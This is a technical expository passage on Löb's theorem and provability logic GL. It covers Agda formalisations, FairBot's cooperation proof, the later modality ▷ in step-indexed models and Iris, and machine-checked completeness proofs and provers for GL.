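An interpretation then assigns an Agda type to each type of the small language, and an Agda value to each program. It sends □T to Term T, and ⊥ to Agda's empty type. If the small language had a program of type ⊥, its interpretation would be a value of the empty type, so the small language is consistent if Agda is. The paper has five versions:

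| Version | Built into the small language | Checked in Agda |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve lines | Löb's theorem, as a rule | the rule has an interpretation |
| With ⊤ and ⊥ | Löb's theorem, as a rule | consistency, no proof of □⊥ → ⊥, no self-interpreter |
| With quines | quines, quotation, D1–D3 | Löb's theorem, consistency, no proof of □⊥ → ⊥ |
| Without built-in quines | quotation, types of syntax trees | the quine, Löb's theorem |
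| For the Prisoner's Dilemma | the rules of GL, including Löb's | mutual cooperation from two assumptions |

In the twelve-line version, Löb's rule turns any f in Term (□X → X) into a program Löb(f) in Term X. To interpret Löb(f), Agda interprets f and applies the result to the syntax tree Löb(f). This terminates because Agda interprets only f, which is smaller than Löb(f), and passes Löb(f) as data.

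This small language has no programs, since the rule needs an existing program to start from. The next version adds a type ⊤ with one value, and that value is its only program. A language without functions obviously has no self-interpreter, so these results matter only if they still hold when the language grows. Gross and colleagues argue that they do, provided that the interpretation is local, meaning that it handles each construct without a case analysis of the construct's arguments. Their general argument is in prose, and Agda checks only the particular languages. *Goedel's 2nd theorem from Loeb's*, by clayrat, uses Idris, a language related to Agda, to add the same rule to a language with variables and functions.

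The version with quines proves Löb's theorem in about a hundred lines instead of assuming it. Given a program f of type □X → X, the proof goes as follows.

1. Use the built-in quine to obtain H, with conversions in both directions between H and □H → X.
2. Define a function g of type □H → □X. Given the code c of a program of type H, it returns the code of a program that converts c's program into a function □H → X and applies this function to c. This step uses D1, D2 and D3.
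3. Apply g and then f to get a function □H → X, and convert it into a program h of type H.
4. Convert h back into a function □H → X and apply it to "h", the source code of h. The result has type X.

These are the steps of the proof for PA, written as a program. D1 to D3 are mild assumptions here because quotation is a basic operation of the language. For example, the Agda interpretation of D3 puts a quotation mark around a syntax tree. The proof assumes D1 to D3, and the interpretation shows that they hold for an actual type of syntax trees.

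The fourth version replaces the built-in quine with a constructed one. It is hard to give the template a type, because the template is a syntax tree with a hole that must accept another syntax tree with a hole, and so on without end. Gödel's coding avoids this because numbers have no such types. Gross and colleagues package each tree with a description of its hole, so that all the packages have the same type. When the program opens a package, it checks the description and returns a dummy tree if the description is wrong, which never happens for the quine itself. This version still assumes the types of syntax trees and an operation that adds a level of quotation, like Python's repr. Gross and colleagues left it to future work to construct both from the ordinary data types of Martin-Löf type theory, the kind of logic on which Agda is based.

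### What the Prisoner's Dilemma code proves

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Gross and colleagues define an Agda type for bots that play this game. A bot receives its own source code and its opponent's, and returns a proposition that is true exactly when the bot cooperates. They prove that CooperateBot always cooperates and that DefectBot never does. They also define FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, but they leave the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself "as an exercise for the reader".

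An appendix does prove cooperation, in a simpler language that has Löb's theorem as a rule but no general type of bots. It proves that, for any propositions A and B, if the language proves □A → B and □B → A, then it proves A ∧ B. The proof starts from □A, which gives □□A by D3. Applying D1 and D2 to □A → B gives □□A → □B, so □B follows, and then A follows by □B → A. The language has now proved □A → A, so by Löb's theorem it proves A. Exchanging A and B in the argument gives B.

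If A means that one FairBot cooperates and B that the other does, this is the expected result. The Agda proof is therefore a machine-checked theorem about the logic, but the reader has to supply the step from the bots' source code to the two assumptions. The code also doesn't search for proofs. The paper suggests making the bots executable with a bounded search, but leaves that outside its scope.

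### Code that type-checks without being about provability

An earlier proof is written in Haskell, a functional language that is not total, so a program can pass the type check even if it is undefined or loops forever. The proof declares the propositional rules, D1 to D3 and both directions of ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) as programs with the right types, but leaves these programs undefined. The compiler checks that the types of the later steps fit together, so the result is an abstract proof that assumes these rules and the fixed point ψ. A reader has to check separately that no step loops forever.

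A commenter then attempted a proof in Agda and defined □A as a data type with one constructor, of type A → □A. Every value of □A therefore contains a value of A, and extracting it gives □A → A. This makes □A and A equivalent, so the box adds nothing. If Löb's theorem held for this □, it would prove every proposition. Agda blocked the proof by rejecting the definition of ψ, but the commenter found that the system became inconsistent when ψ was added by hand.

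The commenter's next version dropped □A → A and postulated A → □A. This is the same misuse of the box rule as in the first section, because an Agda function of type A → □A also accepts values that depend on assumptions. Gross and colleagues avoid the mistake by making each quotation record the assumptions the quoted program depends on.

gelisam, in *Encoding provability logic and Löb's theorem in Haskell*, also avoids it, by using one type for "a is a theorem" and another for □a. D1 then leads from "a is a theorem" to "□a is a theorem", and no function leads from a to □a. The fixed point is still an assumption of the proof, which gelisam tried out on a toy example where a value of □a is a value of a together with a log of the rules used. Reading the value out of the pair gives a function □a → a for every a, and with this function the program loops forever, as the argument about self-interpreters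 predicts. With a function that returns a list of two numbers, the length of the list and a copy of its first entry, the program returns [2, 2]. The code runs correctly, but its □ stands for a log and has nothing to do with provability.

### Critch's request for a proof by quine

In *Open technical problem* (2022), Andrew Critch, who had already proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, asked for a proof that uses quines in another way. He thinks the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then C" is an obstacle for most readers, who are more used to documents that refer to themselves, so he wanted the whole proof to refer to itself. It would first establish that it is itself a proof of C, then use □C → C to conclude C.

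A commenter replied that Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had already given a proof by quine and checked it in Agda. Critch answered that their proof still uses the self-referential sentence. He was right, because their quine produces that sentence, H, rather than the proof.

Another commenter doubted that the first step of Critch's proof could work. The step can't check every line of the proof, the commenter argued, because it would have to check itself and the proof would never end. It could refer to a different proof of C, but the usual argument already provides one. Critch accepted that his proof would need much of the same machinery as the usual one, and some more, but still expected readers to find it more intuitive. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) supports the commenter's objection. It derives both the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem from one general fixed-point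 theorem, and shows that the standard proof of Löb's theorem uses that theorem twice, once for the sentence and once for the rest of the argument. In the Agda version, the second use is the step that applies h to its own source code.

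## Why do program verifiers use a rule named after Löb?

Many proofs about programs look circular. To show that a recursive function never causes an error, one assumes that its recursive calls are safe and then checks the rest of its body. This is legitimate because the program takes at least one step before it reaches a recursive call. Program logics express this with an operator ▷, the later modality. The formula ▷P means that P holds one step of computation later, and the main rule for ▷ is

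from ▷P → P, infer P.

The Löb rule gets its name from Löb's theorem, which has the same form with □ in place of ▷. The rule is much easier to prove than the theorem, because its proof is an ordinary induction on the number of steps. The logic of ▷ is also stronger than that of □, since P → ▷P is valid and P → □P is not.

### A model built from step counts

Step-indexing represents a proposition by the set of step counts at which it holds. For example, the claim that a program causes no error holds at n if the program runs for n steps without one. If the claim holds at 5, it also holds at 4. The sets used are therefore closed downwards, meaning that a set containing n also contains every smaller number. Such a set is empty, consists of the numbers from 0 up to some k, or contains every number. A proposition is valid if it holds at every n.

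The definition of ▷ has two parts:

- ▷P holds at 0, whatever P is.
- ▷P holds at n + 1 exactly when P holds at n.

For example, if P holds from 0 to 4, then ▷P holds from 0 to 5. An implication P → Q holds at n if, at every k up to n, Q holds whenever P does. The condition covers every k up to n so that the set of numbers at which the implication holds is closed downwards.

To prove the Löb rule, suppose that ▷P → P is valid. Since ▷P holds at 0, so does P. If P holds at n, then ▷P holds at n + 1, and so P holds at n + 1. By induction, P holds at every step count.

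The same induction, stopped at n, shows that if ▷P → P holds at n, then P holds at n. So (▷P → P) → P, which logicians call the strong Löb axiom, is also valid. P → ▷P is valid because a proposition that holds at n + 1 also holds at n. The converse, ▷P → P, fails at 0 when P is ⊥.

### An infinite stream

The modality comes from Nakano (2000), in *A Modality for Recursion*, which won a Test-of-Time Award in 2020. Nakano wanted a logic that could handle self-referential formulas, including some that lead to Russell's paradox in ordinary systems. Clouston and Goré (2015), in *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees*, illustrate the use of ▷ with a stream of zeros:

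zeros = 0 : zeros

The colon puts an element in front of a stream. This definition is productive, meaning that a program can compute any finite number of entries in finite time. The definition xs = xs is not, because it never yields a first entry. A compiler could require every recursive reference to come after a colon, but such syntactic checks do not always work well with functions that take other functions as arguments. Nakano's types enforce the requirement instead. A stream of integers has the type

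Stream ≅ ℤ × ▷Stream,

so its first entry is available now and the rest one step later.

Let f(x) = (0, x), which has type Stream when x has type ▷Stream. The Löb rule, read as a statement about types, gives a stream s that equals f applied to s, and this stream is zeros. In the step-count model, one knows the first n + 1 entries at step n. At step 0, f returns a 0 without any information about x. At step 1, it puts another 0 in front of that one, and so on. This kind of definition is called guarded recursion.

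The definition xs = tail(xs), where tail removes the first entry, fails the type check. The Löb rule needs a function from ▷Stream to Stream, but tail takes a Stream and returns a ▷Stream.

### From assembly code to Iris

*A Very Modal Model of a Modern, Major, General Type System* (Appel, Melliès and colleagues, 2007) introduced the symbol ▷ and the name "later" in a proof that well-typed assembly programs are safe. A program can jump to any of its labels, so the safety of each block of code depends on the safety of the others. Let τ give the types of all the labels. The proof assumes ▷τ, which describes the labels the program might reach after at least one step, and checks each block to establish τ. The Löb rule then gives τ without the assumption. This shows that the program is safe for any finite number of steps, which is enough even if it runs forever. Appel and colleagues checked the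 soundness of their type system in Coq.

Step counts also solve a problem with memory cells that can hold values of any type. Whether a value has a given type depends on the types of the cells it points to. Appel and colleagues record these in a "world", and define a type as a set of pairs of a world and a value. Since worlds also contain types, one cannot define either first. With ▷, the meaning of a type at n + 1 depends only on worlds at n, so the two can be defined together.

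*First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues, 2012) turned this method into a general logic in which ▷ applies to both propositions and types. Its model, the topos of trees, has the step-count sets above as its truth values, except that the counts start at 1. The model's types are families of sets, with one set for each step count. A user of the logic can write definitions that look almost like ordinary set theory, with a ▷ in a few places, and doesn't need to calculate with step counts.

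Iris builds on this work. It is a framework for separation logic, in which propositions describe the contents of memory and which code may change them. Iris covers concurrent programs, and *Iris from the ground up* (Jung, Krebbers and colleagues, 2018) lists among its applications a safety proof for a realistic subset of the Rust programming language. All the paper's results are machine-checked in Coq. The proofs refer directly to the rules by which programs execute, so users don't have to trust the logic of Iris separately.

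In Iris, threads share memory under invariants, which are propositions that must hold at all times and may themselves mention invariants. A thread that accesses an invariant P obtains only ▷P. *The Essence of Higher-Order Concurrent Separation Logic* reports that removing ▷ makes the logic inconsistent.

### A program that never stops

Consider a function that increases a number in memory forever:

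loop(l) = (l ← !l + 1; loop(l))

Here !l reads the contents of location l, and ← writes to it. The program would cause an error if l contained something other than a number.

Iris states facts about programs as Hoare triples. The triple {P} e {Q} means that if P holds at the start, e runs without errors, and if e returns, then Q holds. Let l ↦ n mean that l contains n and that the code may change it. The claim T to be proved is that, for every integer n,

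{l ↦ n} loop(l) {False}.

The proof by Löb induction goes as follows.

1. Assume ▷T.
2. Calling loop(l) takes a step. After this step T itself is available, without the ▷.
3. The first command reads n and writes n + 1, so l ↦ n + 1 now holds.
4. The rest of the program is loop(l), and T covers it, with n + 1 in place of n.
5. This proves ▷T → T, so by the Löb rule T holds.

T means that the program never causes an error and never returns, because False would have to hold if it returned. The proof could not use the assumption ▷T until the program took a step. If we could assume T instead of ▷T, we could "prove" the triple for any program without looking at its code.

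These triples don't guarantee that a program terminates; proving that takes a different kind of triple. Birkedal and colleagues use guarded recursion to define a similar notion for their language. A program satisfies Q if it has finished and Q holds, or if it can take a step to a program that satisfies Q later. One application of the Löb rule therefore shows that a program that steps to itself satisfies every Q.

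For recursive functions, Iris also has a rule that hides the ▷. Timany (2026) explains in *The Later and Persistently Modalities* that this rule is sound because a function call takes steps, so a proof can use the recursive assumption only after some steps have passed. The explicit ▷ is for recursive reasoning that doesn't follow the program's steps as directly, as with invariants. The Rocq command for Löb induction is `iLöb`. In *mention how to use iLöb for recursive functions*, Jung advises users to simplify the program before using it, because otherwise the assumption probably won't match the program when they need it.

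Guarded recursion can also define predicates in Iris. Lecture slides from the Iris Project define what it means for a linked list in memory to represent a possibly infinite stream. The stream may have no end, so the definition can't use induction on it and instead refers to itself under a ▷.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

The main version of Iris is still in Rocq, and the Iris Project website has a technical reference for version 4.5. A port to Lean began as Lars König's master's thesis in 2022 and sped up at the beginning of 2026. Liu and Sammler (2026), in *Iris Lean*, report that by 28 May it included the tactic for Löb induction and the adequacy theorem, which turns a result proved in Iris into a fact about the program's runs. The port still lacked the version of the program logic for proving termination. Reservoir (2026), Lean's package index, listed thirteen versions of the port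 by the end of May. *The Iris Tutorial in Lean*, by Birkedal, Gregersen and colleagues, is a Lean edition of the standard course.

Iris is a logic defined inside a proof assistant. Other researchers want to build ▷ into the proof assistant's own type theory, so that users can write guarded programs directly. But the Löb rule gives a program p equal to f(p), and a type-checker that always replaced p by f(p) would never finish. Guarded cubical type theory avoids this by making p and f(p) provably equal without automatically replacing one by the other. Clocked cubical type theory adds several independent clocks, which let users turn guarded streams into ordinary ones.

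*A Modal Deconstruction of Löb Induction* (2025) lists goals for such a theory, including that a program of type "natural number" should compute to an actual numeral and that an algorithm should be able to check types. Early attempts to combine ▷ with a second modality, "always", ruled out both properties even without Löb induction. A later framework for type theories with many modalities has both.

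### How ▷ differs from □

The table compares ▷ in the step-count model with □ as provability in PA. The first column uses □ for both.

| Principle | □ in PA | ▷ |
|---|---|---|
| from A, infer □A | yes | yes |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | yes | yes |
| □(□A → A) → □A | yes | yes |
| A → □A | no | yes |
| (□A → A) → A | no | yes |
| □(A ∨ B) → (□A ∨ □B) | no | yes |
| A ∨ ¬A | yes | no |

The fourth and fifth rows are equivalent given the first three. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (Visser and Litak, 2024) shows this in a few lines.

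Suppose first that A → □A holds for every A, and assume □A → A. Applying the principle to this assumption gives □(□A → A). The third row then gives □A, and the assumption gives A. This proves (□A → A) → A.

For the other direction, suppose strong Löb holds for every formula, and assume A. Let B be A ∧ □A. If □B, then □A, which together with A gives B. So □B → B, and strong Löb gives B, which includes □A. Visser and Litak adapted this argument from one by Dick de Jongh.

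If strong Löb held in PA, PA would prove its own inconsistency. With ⊥ for A, strong Löb becomes (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is classically equivalent to □⊥. Since a contradiction implies everything, □A would then follow for every A. The step-count model avoids this because its logic is intuitionistic, meaning that A ∨ ¬A can fail. In that model, ▷⊥ holds only at 0, so it is not valid. Its negation holds nowhere, so ¬¬▷⊥ is valid, which is all that strong Löb requires here.

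The original system of Appel and colleagues is closer to GL than to Nakano's logic. Their propositions can describe the current state of memory, and something true of memory now may be false later, so P → ▷P can fail. Their system has the Löb rule but not strong Löb, and the rule allows extra assumptions only if they stay true as the program runs. The Updated Scholar's *Discussing “A very modal model of a modern, major, general type system”* conjectures that this logic is exactly GL. Every theorem of GL holds in the system, because it uses classical implication and its relation "later than" is transitive and has no infinite path into the future, and GL's axiom characterises relations of this kind. It remains to show that no other laws hold. The blog post also suggests that Appel and colleagues believed they were using Nakano's logic, but their abstract describes the model as one for the Gödel-Löb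 logic of provability.

### The Y combinator

The proofs for □ and ▷ do share a shape, which is easiest to see in the Y combinator, a construction from the lambda calculus that produces recursion. Given a function f, let g(x) = f(x(x)) and consider g(g). By the definition of g,

g(g) = f(g(g)),

so g(g) is a fixed point of f. To give x a type, we need a type H that is the same as H → P. Every function from P to P then has a fixed point. The identity function would therefore give a program of type P for every P, including ⊥.

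Löb's theorem restricts this construction by adding quotation. As in the Agda proof from the previous section, H is now the same as □H → P, and f has type □P → P. The final program is g("g"), a function applied to its own source code, which would be the Y combinator without the quotation marks.

Nakano's version replaces □ with ▷, so H is the same as ▷H → P and f has type ▷P → P. The law A → ▷A replaces quotation in two places. First, it takes x from ▷H to ▷▷H, as D3 would for □, so that x(x) has type ▷P and f(x(x)) has type P. Second, it takes g from H to ▷H, so that g can be applied to itself. For □, the second use would need D1, which applies only to finished programs. If f is merely an assumption, g contains that assumption and has no source code of its own. This is why GL's □(□P → P) → □P has a box in front of the assumption and strong Löb does not.

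### What this means for arithmetic

A proof in Iris can apply the Löb rule many times without establishing anything about what PA proves. Rocq has checked an induction on step counts, which uses no provability predicate or coding of formulas. Reading ▷ as "provable" would not yield Löb's theorem for PA either, because these proofs freely use P → ▷P, which would then mean that every true sentence is provable, and PA has true sentences that it cannot prove.

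Strong Löb does have an arithmetical meaning for intuitionistic logic. According to *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023), the intuitionistic logic with this axiom is the provability logic of an extension of Heyting arithmetic (PA without the law A ∨ ¬A), where □ stands for a special notion called slow provability. The step-count model satisfies further laws, such as (A → B) ∨ (B → A), because one of any two downward-closed sets of numbers contains the other. Clouston and Goré credit Litak with first observing that this law holds in the topos of trees.

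## Can a computer decide which laws of provability logic hold?

A computer can determine, for any modal formula, whether GL proves it. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2022) describes a prover that does this inside a proof assistant. If GL proves the formula, the prover returns a machine-checked theorem. If not, it returns a small model in which the formula is false. By Solovay's theorem, this result also determines whether PA proves every arithmetical instance of the formula.

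### Models with worlds and arrows

A Kripke model consists of worlds, arrows between some of them, and a list of the letters that are true at each world. The ordinary connectives work as usual at each world. The formula □A is true at a world w if A is true at every world w points to. If w has no outgoing arrows, □A is true there for every A, even ⊥. The formula ◇A, short for ¬□¬A, is true at w if w points to at least one world where A is true.

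The arrows in a model of GL must meet two conditions:

- if w points to x and x points to y, then w points to y (transitivity),
- there is no infinite chain of arrows w₀ → w₁ → w₂ → …

The second condition also stops a world from pointing to itself, because one could then follow the same arrow forever.

Löb's axiom □(□A → A) → □A is true at every world of such a model. Suppose instead that □(□A → A) is true at a world w but □A is false there. Then w points to a world where A is false. If that world points to another world where A is false, we move to it, and we repeat this for as long as we can. There are no infinite chains, so we stop at a world x where A is false, although A is true at every world x points to. This makes □A true at x. By transitivity w points to x, so □A → A is also true at x. Hence A is true at x, a contradiction.

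The other axioms of GL are also true in these models, and its two rules preserve truth throughout a model, so every theorem of GL is true at every world. Maggesi and Perini Brogi also checked that, conversely, if Löb's axiom remains true no matter which letters are true at which worlds, the arrows must meet both conditions.

To show that GL does not prove a formula, it is therefore enough to find one model where it fails. An example is

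□(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p).

For PA, this formula means that if PA proves that it can prove or refute p, then it can prove or refute p. It is false at w in this model:

```
 a: p true      b: p false
        ↖       ↗
            w
```

The worlds a and b have no outgoing arrows, so □p is true at both. Hence □p ∨ □¬p is true at every world w points to, and □(□p ∨ □¬p) is true at w. But □p is false at w because p is false at b, and □¬p is false at w because p is true at a. When □ means provability in PA, every instance of the formula is true, since PA's theorems are true, but PA cannot prove all of them.

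### Why the textbook proof fails for GL

Saitou and Noguchi credit Krister Segerberg with the theorem that such countermodels always exist. By this theorem, called modal completeness, GL proves a formula if and only if it is true in every finite, transitive model in which no world points to itself. These conditions exclude infinite chains, because an infinite chain in a finite model would return to some world, which by transitivity would point to itself.

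For many modal logics, the standard completeness proof uses a single large model. Its worlds are the maximal consistent sets of formulas, which contain each formula or its negation but do not imply a contradiction. The arrows between worlds are chosen so that a formula is true at a world exactly when it is a member of that world. If the logic does not prove A, then some maximal consistent set contains ¬A, so A is false at that world.

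This model does not work for GL. Consider the infinite set

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), …

Any finite number of these formulas are true together at the start of a long enough finite chain, with p₀ true at the next world, p₁ at the one after that, and so on. A derivation uses only finitely many formulas, so the set is consistent. But a world where all of them were true would start an infinite chain, which no model of GL contains. GL is therefore not compact, meaning that a set of formulas can have no model even though every finite part of it has one. The large model must contain a world for this set, so it has an infinite chain and is not a model of GL.

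George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability* avoids the problem by considering only the subformulas of A, the formula to be refuted, and their negations. Maggesi and Perini Brogi adapted this proof to HOL Light, using finite lists instead of sets as worlds. Boolos only sketches how to extend a consistent set to a maximal one, but this is easy with lists, because one can go through the subformulas of A in turn and add each one if the list stays consistent, or its negation if it does not.

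A world w points to a world x if

- for every □B in w, both □B and B are in x,
- some □E is in x while ¬□E is in w.

The first condition makes the arrows transitive, and the second prevents a world from pointing to itself.

It remains to show that if ¬□B is in w, then w points to a world containing ¬B. Take the list containing ¬B, □B, and both C and □C for every □C in w. If it is consistent, it extends to a world x, and w points to x because □B is in x. Suppose it is inconsistent. Then GL proves □B → B from the formulas C and □C. By the box rule and D2, it proves □(□B → B) from the formulas □C and □□C, and □C implies □□C. So □(□B → B) follows from formulas in w, and by Löb's axiom so does □B. This contradicts the consistency of w.

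*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) reports that the proof required about 120 lemmas derived inside GL. Most are routine facts about propositional and modal logic, but HOL Light's automation was not consistently helpful. Sometimes it could not find even the obvious middle formula for chaining two implications. Maggesi and Perini Brogi knew of no earlier machine-checked completeness proof for GL.

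### From finite models to a first prover

GL is decidable. If GL does not prove a formula with n subformulas, the formula has a countermodel with at most 2ⁿ worlds, because each world is determined by which subformulas are true there. A program can therefore check every model up to that size, and if the formula is true in all of them, GL proves it.

This method is hopeless in practice. The formula □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ has five subformulas, which gives a bound of 32 worlds. There are 992 possible arrows between 32 different worlds, so there are more than 10²⁹⁸ ways to choose them. Better methods use memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

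Maggesi and Perini Brogi's first tactic (a program that tries to prove a given goal in the proof assistant) used the completeness theorem to turn "GL proves A" into a statement about all finite models. It then passed this statement to HOL Light's general first-order prover instead of enumerating models. The tactic proved □(p ↔ q) → (□p ↔ □q), which had taken ten lines to prove by hand, but it could not prove □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, one of the simplest instances of Löb's axiom.

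A likely reason is that this formula depends on the models being finite. It fails in the infinite model whose worlds are the natural numbers, with an arrow from each number to every larger one. The arrows are transitive and no world points to itself, but every world has an outgoing arrow, so □⊥ is false everywhere. This makes □⊥ → ⊥ true everywhere, so the formula is false at every world. A proof therefore has to use finiteness, which first-order logic cannot express.

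### A prover with Löb's theorem in its rules

The later prover uses a labelled sequent calculus that Sara Negri designed for GL. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, at least one in Δ is. A labelled calculus attaches a world to each formula, so x : A means "A is true at x", and its sequents can also contain arrows between worlds.

To prove □A at a world x, one normally introduces a new world y, assumes that x points to y, and proves A at y. Negri's rule for GL also lets one assume that □A is true at y. This is legitimate for the reason given in the proof of Löb's axiom. If A is false somewhere above x, then there is a last such world, and □A is true at it, so it is enough to rule out that world.

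This rule makes □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ easy to prove. We assume □(□⊥ → ⊥) at x. To prove □⊥ at x, we introduce y above x with □⊥ true at y, and we must prove ⊥ at y. The assumption at x gives □⊥ → ⊥ at y, and ⊥ follows because □⊥ is true at y.

Maggesi and Perini Brogi describe running the prover on the second incompleteness theorem in the form ¬□⊥ → ¬□◇⊤, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. The formula ◇⊤ is short for ¬□¬⊤ and, like ¬□⊥, expresses consistency.

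1. The completeness theorem reduces the goal to showing that the formula is true at an arbitrary world w of an arbitrary finite model.
2. The prover assumes □¬□¬⊤ at w and has to prove □⊥ at w.
3. Negri's rule introduces a world y above w, with □⊥ true at y. The assumption at w gives ¬□¬⊤ at y, so a proof of □¬⊤ at y would yield the contradiction that the prover needs.
4. Negri's rule introduces a world z above y, where the prover has to prove ¬⊤. But □⊥ is true at y, so ⊥ is true at z, and everything follows from ⊥.

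When no more rules apply and the goal is still unproved, the remaining assumptions describe a countermodel. This happens with the formula □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p). The attempt to prove □p creates a world where p is false, and the attempt to prove □¬p creates another where p is true, as in the drawing above.

In a test, the prover took about 3.5 seconds to prove 56 lemmas that Maggesi and Perini Brogi had earlier derived by hand. It also took a few seconds to prove several facts about incompleteness, including that if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, then Gödel's sentence is neither provable nor refutable in PA. Maggesi and Perini Brogi had not yet compared the prover's speed with that of other GL provers.

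The prover's positive answers are more reliable than its negative ones. When the prover succeeds, the result is an ordinary HOL Light theorem that GL proves the formula. HOL Light has checked every step, so a mistake in the search program could not produce a false theorem. When the search fails, the prover prints a countermodel without checking it. A reader can check small countermodels by hand. Negri proved on paper that the search always ends, but Maggesi and Perini Brogi did not check this result by machine.

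### Later libraries

Most of the completeness proof does not depend on GL. Adapting it to another modal logic mainly requires changing the conditions for an arrow and the step that used Löb's axiom. This is the idea behind HOLMS, a HOL Light library whose first version appeared in November 2024. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (Bilotta, 2025) extended it to four logics: GL, the basic logic K (GL without Löb's axiom), K4 (K with □A → □□A) and T (K with □A → A). Each has a completeness proof, a prover and a program that constructs countermodels. The library had just under 6,000 lines of code.

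In 2026 the HOLMS developers added a prover for Grzegorczyk's logic, in which □ can be read as "provable and true". This logic proves a formula exactly when GL proves the formula obtained by replacing every □B with B ∧ □B. Saitou and Noguchi checked this equivalence in Lean.

Their Lean project also includes Negri's calculus for GL, with a machine-checked proof that the search ends. However, to satisfy Lean, they had to define the search in a way that nobody can use as a tactic, so it doesn't run as a prover. The HOL Light prover does run, but it relies on a paper proof of termination.

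### The dispute over cut elimination

Sequent calculi without labels are older. In a calculus by Giovanni Sambin and Silvio Valentini, Löb's axiom takes the form of the rule

from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A,

where □Γ is Γ with a box in front of each formula. The assumption □A in the premise is the same extra assumption as in Negri's rule.

Such calculi often include the cut rule, which allows us to infer Γ, Σ ⇒ B from Γ ⇒ A and A, Σ ⇒ B. A works like a lemma, proved once and then used. The rule complicates searching backwards from a goal, because the goal doesn't indicate which lemma to try. Without the cut rule, a proof contains only subformulas of what it proves. A cut-elimination theorem shows that every proof with cuts can be converted into one without them.

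The usual conversion replaces each cut by cuts on smaller formulas. In GL this doesn't work so simply. Suppose that a proof cuts on □A, and that the box rule above was the last step on both sides:

- □Γ ⇒ □A, obtained from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A,
- □A, □Σ ⇒ □B, obtained from □B, A, □A, Σ, □Σ ⇒ B.

We would like to cut on A instead, using the two premises. But each premise also has □A on the left, so we first have to remove it from both with new cuts on □A. Maniwa and Kashima (2025), in *Syntactic Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic GL via Nested Sequents*, identify these new cuts as the source of the difficulty. One cut on □A has become two, so it is not obvious that the procedure ever stops.

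According to Saitou and Noguchi, logicians long debated whether the procedure terminates when sequents consist of multisets, in which repeated copies of a formula count separately. They consider the question settled by a later proof on paper. Jude Brighton then gave another termination proof based on "regress trees", which record a backward search for a proof. Rajeev Goré, Revantha Ramanayake and Ian Shillito checked an argument of this kind in Rocq. Maggesi and Perini Brogi say that work clarified many points that had remained obscure on paper.

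The Lean project also proves a cut-elimination theorem, but it uses Kripke models to do so. If a sequent has a proof with cuts, it is true in all models, so by completeness it also has a proof without cuts. This argument shows that a cut-free proof exists without converting the original one, so it doesn't show whether the conversion procedure stops.

Maniwa and Kashima avoid a special measure of progress by using nested sequents, which can contain other sequents. They report ambiguities in Francesca Poggiolesi's earlier proof for a similar calculus. Their own proof uses only straightforward inductions, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no machine-checked version. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (Lyon and Taher, 2026) is an example of continuing work on faster search in related calculi. For intuitionistic logic with the strong Löb axiom,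 *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* includes machine-checked proofs of termination and cut elimination.

### Uniform interpolation

Cut-free calculi are also useful for proving Craig interpolation, which states that if GL proves A → B, then there is a formula C, containing only letters that occur in both A and B, such that GL proves A → C and C → B. For example, GL proves □(p ∧ q) → □(p ∨ r), and □p is an interpolant.

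Uniform interpolation is stronger because one chooses C before knowing B. For any formula A and letter q, there is a formula C without q that A implies and that implies every q-free consequence of A. If A is □(p ∧ q), then C is again □p. If □p is true at a world, making q true at every world makes □(p ∧ q) and all its consequences true there. Any consequence that doesn't mention q must already have been true before the change.

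Hugo Férée, Iris van der Giessen, Sam van Gool and Ian Shillito checked uniform interpolation for GL in Rocq in 2024. They followed a published proof by Marta Bílková that uses sequent calculi. Saitou and Noguchi report that the Rocq work revealed a gap in her construction, which Férée and colleagues corrected. They also checked the theorem for K and for intuitionistic strong Löb logic.

### Solving self-referential sentences

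The diagonal lemma produces a sentence that refers to itself, such as Gödel's "I am not provable". Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently showed that GL can describe such sentences without self-reference.

**Fixed-point theorem.** Let A(p) be a formula in which every occurrence of p is inside a box. Then there is a formula D, containing only the other letters of A, such that GL proves D ↔ A(D). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent in GL.

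The condition on p is necessary. If A(p) is ¬p, the theorem would require D ↔ ¬D, which is a contradiction. If A(p) is p, every formula is a solution.

Gödel's sentence corresponds to p ↔ ¬□p. In a finite model, □p is true at the worlds with no outgoing arrows, so p is false there. Every other world points to at least one of these worlds, because following arrows must eventually lead to one and the arrows are transitive. So □p is false and p is true at every other world. This means p is true exactly at the worlds with an outgoing arrow, which are the worlds where ¬□⊥ is true. So D is ¬□⊥, and Gödel's sentence is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA. The formula that the HOL Light prover proved above is one half of the equivalence between ¬□⊥ and ¬□¬□⊥.

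Other self-referential sentences have equally simple solutions:

| Sentence | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| I am not provable (Gödel) | p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
| I am provable (Henkin) | p ↔ □p | ⊤ |
| I am refutable (Jeroslow) | p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ |
| If I am provable, then q (Löb) | p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q |

The last row shows that the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem is provably equivalent to the theorem's hypothesis, □φ → φ. The world-by-world calculation also gives the outcome when two modal agents, whose decision rules are formulas of GL, play each other.

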